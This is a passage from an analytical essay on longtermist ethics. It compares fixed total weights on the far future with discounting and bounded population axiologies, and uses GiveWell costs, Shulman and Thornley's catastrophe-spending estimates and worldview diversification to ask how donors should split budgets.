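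Bounded functions of this kind appeared in population ethics well before the longtermism debate. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, trace the idea that extra lives have diminishing value to Thomas Hurka in 1983, and note that Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a version of it in 1989. In the simplest version, the value of a population is

V = average welfare × h(number of people),

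where h rises ever more slowly towards a limit. The theory lies between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which looks only at the average. While h is still nearly straight, adding people matters about as much as the total view implies. As h approaches its limit, only the average matters.

Tarsney and Thomas consider ten billion existing people at a welfare level of 1. An agent can either double these people's welfare or create new people at a level of 1.5. On the total view, creating more than about 6.7 billion new people is better than doubling. On the average view, doubling is always better, because no number of new people can raise the average above 1.5. Diminishing value from extra lives likewise caps what population size alone can contribute. But if average welfare could rise without limit, V could too, unless the theory also bounds the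 value of a higher average.

One might expect such theories to keep huge futures from dominating. Tarsney and Thomas show that they often fail to, because the population in the formula includes everyone who ever lives, and most of them are beyond our influence. Take a background population of Z people with average welfare b, and add k people with welfare w. The average changes by

k(w − b)/(Z + k).

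If Z is much larger than k, this is close to k(w − b)/Z, so twice as many new people make about twice the difference, as they do when an agent simply adds up value. The result matches critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a set level, here b. Theories in which extra lives add diminishing value converge on the same result, because they behave like the average view once h is nearly flat.

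Z could be very large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years. If animals are weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total for mammals is still about 10¹³. There may also be distant civilisations that we could never affect.

In their worked example, the present generation consists of 10¹⁰ people at a welfare level of 1. There is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives at a welfare level of 2. The background population has an average welfare of zero. The table converts their results into the share of its welfare that the present generation should give up to reduce the probability of the catastrophe by one in a billion.

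| Theory | Background population | Sacrifice worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | none | 0.0000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | any | 2% |

For theories on which extra lives have diminishing value, Tarsney and Thomas cannot say in general how large Z must be, because h could stay nearly straight up to any size. While it did, the theory would resemble total utilitarianism, so it would not limit how much large futures count either. Their result does not apply to some theories that do not simply add up value. One of these gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person, but Tarsney and Thomas find its other implications even harder to believe.

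Their result does not apply to the function U. The population theories apply the same curve to near-term and future people, so a larger background shrinks the value of helping either group, and the ratio between them no longer reflects the cap. In U, near-term value has its own term outside g, so shrinking the far-future term reduces its weight.

If f included a background population of past and unreachable lives ten times as large as c, the exponential curve would already be almost flat, and the entire far future could add only about 0.00002 to U instead of 0.5. An agent who uses a bounded function therefore has to leave those lives out of f.

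Tarsney and Thomas criticise a similar restriction, which counts only those whom present actions could still affect. They think we have reason to make the world as a whole better, not just the part that lies in our future. This objection has less force against an agent with a fixed total weight, who has already given up that impartial view by treating the next hundred years differently from everything after.

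### Rescaling when beliefs change

An agent can also set F at its current estimate of the best possible future and revise g whenever the estimate changes. The far future then always has exactly half of the weight by the agent's own estimate, but the agent's preferences between outcomes now depend on its beliefs.

Suppose the agent thinks on Monday that the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives. With N at 10¹⁰ and a 50/50 split, a billion extra future lives are worth a thousand near-term lives, so it would choose them over saving one person now. On Tuesday it learns that the future could hold 10²⁴ lives. A billion future lives are now worth a hundred-thousandth of a near-term life, so it would save the one person instead, even though the two outcomes are the same as on Monday.

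In ordinary expected utility theory, evidence changes the probabilities of outcomes but not their utilities. The agent in this example instead has one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday. Under a share-of-potential function, future lives also count for less when F is larger, but F is part of each outcome's description, and the agent's ranking of fully described outcomes never changes.

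Rescaling to the options at hand is even less stable. Suppose an agent sets N at 10¹⁰, gives near-term and far-future value equal weight, and scores far-future value as a fraction of the most that any available option offers. Option A gives 10¹⁰ near-term lives and 2 × 10¹⁵ far-future lives, and option B gives 5 × 10⁹ and 10¹⁶. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.75, so the agent picks B. Adding option C, with no near-term lives and 10¹⁷ far-future lives, makes the far-future maximum ten times larger and changes the scores to 0.51 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for C. The agent now switches from B to A because C is available, even though it rejects C.

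## How do the two kinds of weight rank long-term against near-term benefits?

Suppose a donor can spend one billion dollars either to save people who would otherwise die in the next few years or to lower the probability of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. The figures are illustrative but close to those people use in this debate.

GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. According to its *Our Top Charities*, the average cost per life saved between 2022 and 2024 ranged from about $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. At $5,000 per life, the billion dollars would save 200,000 lives.

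The grant-maker Coefficient Giving committed exactly this sum in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), and warned that extra money would do less good per dollar than earlier donations had. The cost of saving a life already varies a lot from place to place. In a guide, GiveWell (2021, revised November 2025) compares a grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria, at about $3,500 per life saved, with one in Togo, at $6,500. Even so, GiveWell expects its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

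The figure of 1 in 100,000 matches Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about work on AI safety. With 10¹⁴ lives to come, their figure of 100 lives per $100 implies a reduction of that size for each billion dollars. Their estimates for pandemic preparedness imply a much smaller reduction, about 1 in 500 million.

### The value of the cut in extinction risk

For now, we take the near-term range N to be the eight billion people alive today. We assume that extinction would kill all of them and take the far future from the top of its scale to the bottom, and we ignore any effects that saving lives now has on later centuries.

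If only the 8 billion people alive today count, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth the equivalent of 80,000 lives. Under a fixed total weight of 50%, the whole far future is worth as much as those 8 billion lives. Extinction is then as bad as losing 16 billion near-term lives, so the same reduction is worth the equivalent of 160,000 lives.

| How the agent values the far future | Value of the cut, in life-equivalents | Cost of each |
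|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Fixed total weight of 50% | 160,000 | $6,250 |
| Fixed total weight of 90% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10¹⁶ lives, each at half weight | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 cents |
| 10¹⁶ lives, each at full weight | 10¹¹ | 1 cent |

An agent who gives the far future 50% of the weight should save the 200,000 lives now, but only by a small margin. If saving a life cost more than $6,250, as it did in Togo, the agent should reduce extinction risk instead. GiveWell calls its own numbers "extremely rough", so this gap is too small to show which option is better. At $5,000 per life, the two options are equally good when the far future has 60% of the weight. For an agent who counts 10¹⁶ future lives in full, reducing extinction risk is 500,000 times better than saving lives now. If the agent halves the value of each future life, reducing the risk is still 250,000 times better.

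The general rule follows from the utility function in the previous section. Measured in near-term lives, preventing extinction is worth

N + (w_F/w_N) × N × (change in the far-future score).

The score can change by at most 1, so a fixed weight multiplies the value of preventing extinction by at most 1 + w_F/w_N, however large the future is. Since the weights add up to 1, this equals 1/w_N. The multiplier is 2 when the near term has half the weight, 10 when it has a tenth and 100 when it has a hundredth. Matching the last row of the table would take a multiplier of 1.25 million, which would leave the near term with 0.00008% of the weight.

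The multiplier can easily be smaller than this maximum. Instead of 160,000 life-equivalents, the cut is worth 120,000 if extinction is halfway up the far-future scale, and only 80,800 if survival would lead to a future that scores 0.01.

How far the near term extends matters just as much. Counting births over the next century as near-term value, at roughly 130 million a year, adds 13 billion lives and raises N to 21 billion. The cut is then worth 210,000 life-equivalents with no weight on the far future and 420,000 with a weight of 50%. The multiplier is still 2, but the donor's choice changes because the cut now beats saving 200,000 lives at either weight. Children whose lives are saved now will have children too, which narrows the gap.

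### The same choice under discounting

An agent who discounts at 1% a year can reach a similar valuation. If 130 million people are born every year forever, their discounted total is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ lives. Under the fixed 50% weight, the whole far future counts for 8 × 10⁹ lives when N is eight billion. Including the people alive today, the cut is worth 210,000 life-equivalents under discounting and 160,000 under the fixed weight.

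But the value comes from different centuries under the two kinds of weight. Under discounting, everyone born after year 1,000 counts for only about 590,000 lives in total. A fixed total weight doesn't discount later lives within the far future. If the score is linear, a life in year one million adds exactly as much as a life in year 101.

The two approaches therefore rank projects whose benefits arrive late very differently. The table keeps N at eight billion and F at 10¹⁶, which is about 77 million years of births at the current rate.

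| Project | Every life at full weight | Discounting at 1% a year | Fixed total weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk of extinction now by 1 in 100,000 | 10¹¹ | 210,000 | 160,000 |
| Cut the risk of extinction in year 1,000 by 1 in 100,000 | 10¹¹ | 6 | 80,000 |
| Save one million lives in year 500 | 1,000,000 | 6,700 | 0.8 |

The last row could describe a safer store for nuclear waste. An agent who discounts would give up thousands of lives today to build it, while an agent with the fixed weight wouldn't give up even one, because a million lives are a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶. A fixed total weight favours changes that affect a large share of the future and gives almost no value to an ordinary benefit that arrives in a few centuries.

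The result in the middle row depends on using the straight line. On the exponential curve from the previous section, with c = 10¹⁰, the 117 billion people born between years 100 and 1,000 would already bring the score close to its limit, so preventing the later extinction would be worth less than one life-equivalent.

### Does a fixed weight still call for more spending?

Manheim claimed that his view would require overwhelmingly more effort against existential risk than the world makes now. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion about governments without giving the far future any weight. Thornley also took part in the 2021 exchange.

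Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or about 1.85% per decade. For the United States, they recommend a package that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

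That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies estimate what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and the Department of Transportation's lowest figure is equivalent to $7 million per life saved. At that value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later, and discount at 7% a year. The package is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

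The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the package reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a modest claim, and their best estimate is 0.5 points. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the benefits would not cover the costs on their cautious assumptions.

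If these estimates are roughly correct, Manheim is right that governments should spend more, but they can reach that conclusion without his fixed weight. A 50% weight at most doubles the benefit of preventing extinction, and it adds nothing to the benefit of preventing a catastrophe from which humanity would fully recover.

His claim is less secure for a donor who can save lives abroad for $5,000 each. Preventing the deaths of five billion people with a probability of 0.1% saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, so Shulman and Thornley's package costs $80,000 per life, or $16,000 on their best estimate. Even if every catastrophe it prevented would have caused extinction, a 50% weight would only reduce that figure to $5,000 per life-equivalent, the same as GiveWell's programmes. However, a donor could fund only the package's most effective measures, which should do better than its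 average.

A fixed weight also changes which catastrophes matter most, though only moderately. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% this century, so about one in fifty full-scale nuclear wars would destroy humanity's prospects. If such a war kills five billion people, a 50% weight raises the value of preventing it by only 3%, but doubles the value of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone. Preventing the pandemic is 1.6 times as valuable as preventing the war if only present people count, 3.1 times with the fixed weight, and about 50 times if 10¹⁶ future lives count in full. Shulman and Thornley likewise expect strong longtermists to move money from nuclear risks towards AI and pandemics.

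Shulman and Thornley argue that this extra spending would achieve relatively little once governments had paid for everything that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. One reason is that each measure against a risk leaves less of it for the next measure to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. They do not measure how quickly returns fall in practice. If returns fall steeply, the choice between a 50% weight and a 99% weight would affect the world's safety much less than one would expect from the multipliers.

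### The burden of proof

Manheim also claimed that any split between near-term and far-future value changes the burden of proof. Under strong longtermism, he argued, there is a clear case for any measure we expect to reduce existential risk, and the only possible objection is that it would increase the risk. On a weaker view, we can ask whether the reduction is worth what people would lose in the near term.

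The billion-dollar example shows how large the reduction has to be before it beats saving 200,000 lives.

| How the agent values the far future | Smallest cut in extinction risk worth $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 in 40,000 |
| Fixed total weight of 50% | 1 in 80,000 |
| Fixed total weight of 90% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10¹⁶ lives, each at full weight | 1 in 50 billion |
| 10²⁴ lives, each at full weight | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁸ |

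Taken literally, Manheim's contrast is overstated. An agent who counts 10¹⁶ lives in full still has a threshold for how much a project must reduce risk, and must also compare each project with other ways of reducing the same risk. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism also sets aside options that do net harm in the near future. But nobody could tell a reduction of 1 in 50 billion from no reduction, so in practice the dispute would be about whether a project helps or does harm, much as Manheim said.

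On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, if 10¹⁶ lives count in full, spending the billion on pandemic preparedness is worth 20 million life-equivalents and spending it on AI safety is worth 10¹¹. Both easily beat saving lives now. With a fixed weight of 50%, they are worth 32 and 160,000 respectively, and neither beats saving lives now. Pandemic preparedness would have to be about 6,000 times more effective against extinction to do so through that benefit alone. This calculation leaves out most of its benefit, which comes from outbreaks that would not end humanity.

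A fixed weight therefore makes the size of the effect matter, as cost-benefit analysis requires, but it doesn't make that size easier to estimate. Under a fixed weight, the decision may depend on whether a project lowers extinction risk by 1 in 80,000 or by 1 in 800,000, and no experiment can show which is correct.

A fixed total weight also limits the sacrifices that a small reduction in extinction risk can justify. If 10¹⁶ future lives count in full, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth ten billion lives, more than everyone alive. If the long-term future gets a fixed 50% of the weight, the same reduction is worth 16,000 lives. Large reductions can still justify terrible losses, since lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth 160 million lives. But 80 million of those come from the present generation's own chance of survival, so an agent who cared only about people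 alive today would face the same kind of choice.

Shulman and Thornley think the sacrifices strong longtermism requires make it unusable as a basis for democratic policy. A government that followed it might cut pensions, medical care and spending on parks to subsidise safety research or pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not keep such a government in office. A fixed weight of 50% would require far smaller sacrifices, but they could still be more than voters would accept.

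### When no one now alive is at stake

The multiplier of two is of little use for projects that do nothing for present people, because doubling zero gives zero. For these projects, the limit is the value of the whole far future, (w_F/w_N) × N, multiplied by the change in probability.

The clearest example is refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. They would save very few of the people alive today, but they might prevent extinction. Suppose the donor's billion dollars paid for refuges that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. An agent who valued only present people would see almost no value in them. With a fixed weight of 50%, the refuges would be worth 80,000 life-equivalents at $12,500 each, so saving lives now would still be the better choice. With a weight of 90%, they would be worth 720,000 life-equivalents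 at about $1,400 each, and the agent should build them.

Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist good" and propose that governments instead decide how much to spend on them by asking how much citizens would pay to uphold their own moral commitments, including any concern for future generations. There is some precedent for this in the US Department of Justice's assessment of a rule on access to buildings, which included what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

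If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such goods, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. The $5 is an assumption, but they cite evidence that concern for the future can grow. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These answers don't show that people would pay, though, because respondents only had to give their opinion.

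This willingness to pay limits the far future's influence much as a fixed weight does, because the $5 stays the same whether the future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10²⁴. But the weight it implies depends on how much the refuges cut extinction risk. Suppose people would pay at most $1.65 billion for refuges that cut the risk by 1 in 100,000. They then value the whole far future at $165 trillion, or about 24 million American lives at $7 million each. With N set at the US population of 330 million, that corresponds to a fixed weight of about 7%. If the same refuges cut the risk by only 1 in a million, it corresponds to 42%. At a weight of 50%, the government should be willing to pay up to $23 billion for the 1-in-100,000 cut.

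Lasting changes to institutions are also harder to rank, because their value depends on how long they last. Suppose a reform takes effect in 100 years and makes everyone's life 10% better for as long as it lasts. At a discount rate of 1%, it is worth about 478 million life-equivalents whether it lasts a thousand years or for ever, because benefits after the first thousand years get almost no weight. With a fixed weight of 50%, N at eight billion and F at 10¹⁶, it is worth about 10,400 life-equivalents if it lasts a thousand years and 800 million if it lasts for ever.

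An agent with a fixed weight therefore needs to know whether a reform will be permanent, which is hard to predict. Greaves and Tarsney point out that it is obvious how the effects of extinction would persist, while most other attempts to improve the far future rely on speculation about very long chains of causes. If the reform had a 1% chance of lasting for ever and would otherwise last a thousand years, it would be worth about eight million life-equivalents, and nearly all of that value would come from the 1% chance of permanence.

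## Does a fixed weight mean a fixed share of the budget?

In the comparisons so far, the donor gave the whole billion dollars to one project, even when the near term and the far future had equal weight. Equal weights don't require the donor to spend $500 million on each. An agent who splits the money evenly can end up with less value in both the near term and the far future than a different allocation would have produced.

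### Ord's three options

In the discussion under Manheim's post, Thornley illustrated the point from Ord's talk with three projects, A, B and C. An agent who splits its money equally between the best near-term project and the best long-term project funds A and C. An agent who gives near-term and long-term value equal weight and adds them up spends everything on B.

The numbers in this table are made up, and are not Ord's. They show what the whole budget would achieve.

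| Spending | Near-term value | Far-future value | Sum with weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Everything on B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Everything on C | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Half on A, half on C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent who divides its money never funds B, because B is only second best for both the near term and the far future. Yet B is better than the even split on both counts, so it Pareto-dominates the split. The agent can see that the split is a mistake without knowing how much near-term value a unit of far-future value is worth.

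The example depends on B being good enough. If B gave only 4 of each kind of value, the even split would produce more of both.

### Why a weighted sum backs a single option

If w is the weight on near-term value in the table, A scores 10w, B scores 7 and C scores 10(1 − w). The agent should spend everything on C if w is below 30%, everything on B if it is between 30% and 70%, and everything on A if it is above 70%. It has no reason to divide the money, though at exactly 30% or 70% two options tie and any split between them is equally good.

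*The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof, extends this result to almost any utility function. If utility changes smoothly with the amount each charity receives, then each charity's gain per dollar is almost constant for a small enough gift, so the donor should give everything to the charity with the highest gain per dollar. If the donor is unsure which charity that is, the same argument applies to expected gains. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, likewise argues that donors in simple cases maximise expected utility by choosing one charity. He thinks the risk aversion that leads people to diversify their own investments is inappropriate when the money is for others.

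The switch can be abrupt, as it is for the donor in the previous section. The two projects were equally good when the far future had 60% of the weight. At 59%, the whole billion should go to saving lives, and at 61%, it should all go to reducing extinction risk.

Manheim replied to Thornley that the 50% applies to the future as a whole, and this changes which option is best. Suppose each point of near-term value in the table is one life and each point of far-future value is a million future lives. As before, 10¹⁰ near-term lives and 10¹⁶ far-future lives are at stake. If each future life counts half as much as a near-term life, A is worth 10 near-term lives, B about 3.5 million and C 5 million, so C is best. Under a fixed total weight of 50%, a million future lives are worth one near-term life. A and C are then worth 10 each and B is worth 14, so B is best. Under the same fixed weight, A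 would be best if the future could hold 10²⁴ lives. In each case the agent spends the whole budget on one option.

A curved far-future score usually makes no difference either. Money spent on preventing extinction changes the probability of a large future rather than its size, and expected utility rises linearly with that probability. If a second billion dollars lowers the risk by as much as the first did, it is worth as much as the first, whatever the shape of the curve.

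### What diminishing returns do

Donors can have good reason to split a budget because money becomes less effective as more of it goes to the same place. "Philanthropic diversification", an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the simple argument for giving to a single charity to a 1997 essay by Steven Landsburg, but makes an exception for very large gifts and very small charities. Once a gift has paid for a charity's best work, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. "The one charity theorem" adds that a donor may do best by funding two projects if each is known to need a small, fixed sum to go ahead.

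With diminishing returns, the donor should divide the money so that the last dollar spent in each area does the same amount of good. Suppose the cost of saving one more life rises steadily from $4,000 to $6,500 as the donor spends the billion on near-term projects, while every dollar spent on reducing extinction risk is equally effective. These figures are also invented, though GiveWell's estimates cover a similar range. With a weight of 50% on the far future, reducing extinction risk costs $6,250 per life-equivalent, so the donor should fund near-term projects until saving another life costs $6,250 and spend the rest on reducing extinction risk.

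| Weight on the far future | Spent on saving lives now | Spent on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 billion | nothing |
| 50% | $900 million | $100 million |
| 60% | $400 million | $600 million |
| 70% | nothing | $1 billion |

The budget is now divided at some weights, but the shares don't match the weights. The far future's share rises from 0% to 100% as its weight rises from 48% to 68%. Different costs would give a different table, even if the agent's values stayed the same.

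People have limits of this kind too. William Kiely, another participant in the 2021 discussion, accepted that nearly all expected value lies in the long-term future, but thought he might still do best to devote only half his time and effort to it. He argued that trying to give much more would make him less productive.

### When the share equals the weight

There is one well-known utility function for which the best share of the budget does equal the weight. It uses logarithms:

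U = w ln(n) + (1 − w) ln(f).

Here n and f are again the amounts of near-term and far-future value. Suppose the agent has a budget M and spends x of it on the near term. Each dollar produces a units of near-term value or b units of far-future value, so n = ax and f = b(M − x). Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

U = w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(M − x) + w ln(a) + (1 − w) ln(b).

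The last two terms don't depend on x, so they can't affect the choice. U is highest where a little more spending on either side would add the same amount:

w/x = (1 − w)/(M − x), which gives x = wM.

An agent with w at 50% should therefore spend half of its money on the near term, however effective spending is on either side. If a discovery makes far-future spending a million times more effective, each extra dollar buys a million times more far-future value. But the agent already has a million times more of that value, and under a logarithm this makes each extra unit worth a millionth as much. The two effects cancel, so the shares stay the same.

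The same preferences can be written as a product, nʷ × f¹⁻ʷ. Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas function and traditionally use it to relate a country's output to its labour and capital. *Multiplicative Factors in Games and Cause Prioritization* (2015) argues that many of the causes effective altruists support multiply rather than add, which favours spreading effort across them. *When causes multiply* extends this idea to causes that respond differently to spending. If 1% more of one input raises the result by 1%, and 1% more of another raises it by 0.1%, the first should get ten times as much money. The post uses the example of economic and cultural progress, since a rich society could be a dystopia if it had no culture, and people would starve without an economy however cultured they were.

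Even with this function, the agent shouldn't necessarily divide its money between A and C, because the result x = wM assumes that every project helps only the near term or only the far future, and B helps both. With w at 50%, the logarithmic agent also spends everything on B, which yields 7 units each of near-term and far-future value, compared with 5 of each from splitting the money between A and C. With w at 80%, it should spend a third on A, two thirds on B and nothing on C, for 8 units of near-term value and about 4.7 of far-future value.

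The result also assumes that all the value in the world comes from the agent's own budget. Suppose instead that other people already spend $100 billion on the near term and $1 billion on the far future, that value on each side is proportional to total spending, and that w is 50%. An extra dollar spent on the far future then raises U 100 times as much as one spent on the near term. A donor with $10 million should give all of it to the far future, and should split the money only if they had more than $99 billion. If w were 99.5%, the same donor should give everything to the near term, so the weight still matters, but only because it determines which side gets the whole gift.

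"When causes multiply" concedes this point. The effective altruism community can hardly change the world's overall ratio of spending, so the calculation will often pick out a single cause for it. A commenter on the post gave the example of lowering the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%, which would be an enormous achievement but might make saving lives today only a fraction of a percent more valuable. The commenter thought diminishing returns within each cause mattered much more than multiplication between causes.

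The logarithm also differs from a fixed total weight in that it has no cap. With w at 50%, raising the number of future lives from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ is worth as much as multiplying all near-term value by 100 million. The function has no floor either. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of a far future with no value would outweigh every finite benefit. An agent who controls all the spending can use this function to fix the far future's share of the budget, but not to fix the far future's total weight.

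### A foundation that divides its money

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has long divided its money between different outlooks on how to do good, which it calls worldview diversification. In the 2021 discussion, Todd said this practice looked more like dividing one's effort than like using an evenly weighted value function.

Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that if it judged every grant by one measure, such as lives improved per dollar, it expected to put nearly all its money behind a single outlook. It preferred to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard. One would aim at good long-term outcomes for civilisation, one at helping people in the shorter term, and one at helping animals as well as people.

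One reason was that Open Philanthropy saw no neutral unit for comparing the outlooks. Suppose a funder is unsure whether a chicken's welfare counts for 1% of a human's or for nothing. If the funder uses the value of a human life as the fixed unit, it would spend a great deal on chickens even if there were only a 10% chance that they count. If it uses the value of a chicken's life instead, a human life is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and it would spend the money on humans even if there were only a 10% chance of the astronomical number. Open Philanthropy thought a similar problem arose in comparing the near term with the long term.

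It also had practical reasons. It would be unable to observe most of the impact of a purely long-termist portfolio, which would make it hard to learn from mistakes or build a track record. And under a long-termist standard, it might turn down even an extraordinary chance to help people now, because the future is so large.

Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half of its capital to long-termist work and about 10% to "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's recommendations. One version of its near-term outlook would have counted future generations up to a limit of 10 to 100 times the number of people alive. At that limit, the far future would have 91% to 99% of the total weight. Manheim proposed the same kind of cap three years later, but a much lower one. Open Philanthropy considered limiting both the far future's value and its share of the budget, and a grant-maker can adopt either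 limit without the other.

Coefficient Giving took its current name in late 2025 and published a new explanation of the practice around the same time, as Jeremy Klemin noted in its newsletter. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four outlooks: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It gives diminishing returns as a further reason to divide the money, and suggests that small donors may reasonably choose a single area. Coefficient Giving accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and doesn't claim to have a precise formula for the shares.

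Outsiders can't easily tell how the shares change in practice. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had increased its funding for 2026, but an increase in dollars doesn't show that GiveWell's share of the total rose. Coefficient Giving now publishes only selected grants, according to a forum user who replied to Eric Dalva.

### Trading between outlooks

Strictly fixed budgets can waste money over time as well as between projects. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) points out that the grants a funder makes and rejects imply an exchange rate between causes. In Sempere's example, one year's decisions imply that a unit of progress in one area is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in another. If the opportunities change the next year and the budgets don't, the new decisions can imply a rate outside that range.

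To see what is lost, suppose that the last million dollars in the near-term budget would save 250 lives this year and 200 next year. The last million in the far-future budget would reduce extinction risk by 10 in a billion this year and 20 in a billion next year. If the funder moves a million from the far future to the near term this year and a million back next year, it saves 50 more lives and reduces extinction risk by another 10 in a billion. Each side's total spending over the two years stays the same.

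Defenders of divided budgets can answer that the managers of each budget may trade with each other. Open Philanthropy suggested in 2018 that the long-term side could receive extra money if the risk of civilisational collapse proved high, and give some up if it proved low. The managers can also pay for a project together, which would bring back option B.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes deals of this kind between people with different moral views. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead, which each considers a good cause but not the best one. Ord says one person can make a similar bargain between two standards. Someone who wants to visit Paris but worries about the climate could fly there and pay to offset twice the flight's emissions.

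In the example with A, B and C, suppose one team controls the near-term half of the budget and another controls the far-future half. The table shows what the two teams achieve together.

| | Far-future team funds C | Far-future team funds B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term team funds A | 5 near, 5 far | 8.5 near, 3.5 far |
| Near-term team funds B | 3.5 near, 8.5 far | 7 near, 7 far |

Both teams prefer funding B together to funding A and C separately. But whatever the other team does, the near-term team gets more near-term value by funding A, and the far-future team gets more far-future value by funding C. They therefore need an agreement that each can rely on. This should be easier inside one foundation, whose managers can hold both teams to it, than between separate donors. Since funding B together doubles the money behind it, the agreement is worthwhile for each team only if B is more than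 half as good as that team's favourite by its own standard.

Sempere accepts that trade can fix the flaw but considers it a roundabout solution. The exchange rate the two sides settle on would depend on their negotiating skill and stubbornness. He thinks a funder would probably satisfy its preferences better by asking directly how much it values each kind of outcome. Coefficient Giving doubts that a common scale for such comparisons exists. This doubt is a reason not to adopt a single exchange rate, but it doesn't justify passing up B, which is better than the split on both scales.

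The harder problem is finding projects like B. Sempere concedes that estimates of value are well developed for global health but very rudimentary for speculative long-term work, so a funder may not be able to tell whether a project's far-future value is 7 or 4. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million and be worth it for a foundation with tens of billions.

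## What if the size of the future is unknown?

Two sides with separate budgets can gain by trading across possible worlds as well as across years. One side gets more of the money if the future turns out to be small, and the other gets more if it turns out to be huge. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, described such a trade on LessWrong in October 2014. This kind of trade creates a serious problem for an agent who wants the far future to have the same weight whatever its size.

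### Tom and Eve

Dai imagined two people, Tom and Eve, who don't know how much computation the universe can support. That amount limits how much life and thought the universe can ever contain. They think it is equally likely to be about 10¹²⁰ operations or a finite number so large that nobody could write out its digits. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve is an egoist with a high discount rate.

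Tom and Eve agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve gains $450,000 in expectation. Tom loses the same amount in expectation, but he gains by his own standard because money can do so much more good in the large universe.

Most people share some of Tom's concerns and some of Eve's. One proposal for such people is the moral parliament, in which imagined delegates for each moral theory bargain and vote on what to do. Dai pointed out that these delegates would make the same deal. Some of them care most about what Bostrom calls astronomical waste, the loss of all the worthwhile lives that the universe's unused resources could have supported. Those delegates would give up their votes in a small universe to get more votes in a large one.

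Dai took 10¹²⁰ operations to be the best current estimate, so we seem to live in the small universe. If his own parliament had made the deal in time, the delegates who care about astronomical waste would now have almost no influence. But Dai still cared about astronomical waste. He asked whether he should act as if the deal had been made, and whether his parliament should make such deals from now on, since the size of the universe is still uncertain.

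The second question matters more here. Once an agent knows that the universe is small, the deal no longer benefits both sides, because it can no longer make up for what the far future loses. But the estimates of future lives in the first section range from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵, and that much uncertainty leaves plenty of room for trade.

### A trade between two universes

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and will soon learn which of two equally likely universes it lives in, a small one or a large one. One part of the agent values only the near term, and the other values only the far future. Each part is due to get 50 in either universe. Money spent on the near term does the same amount of good in both universes. Each unit spent on the far future produces one unit of value in the small universe and 1,000 in the large one.

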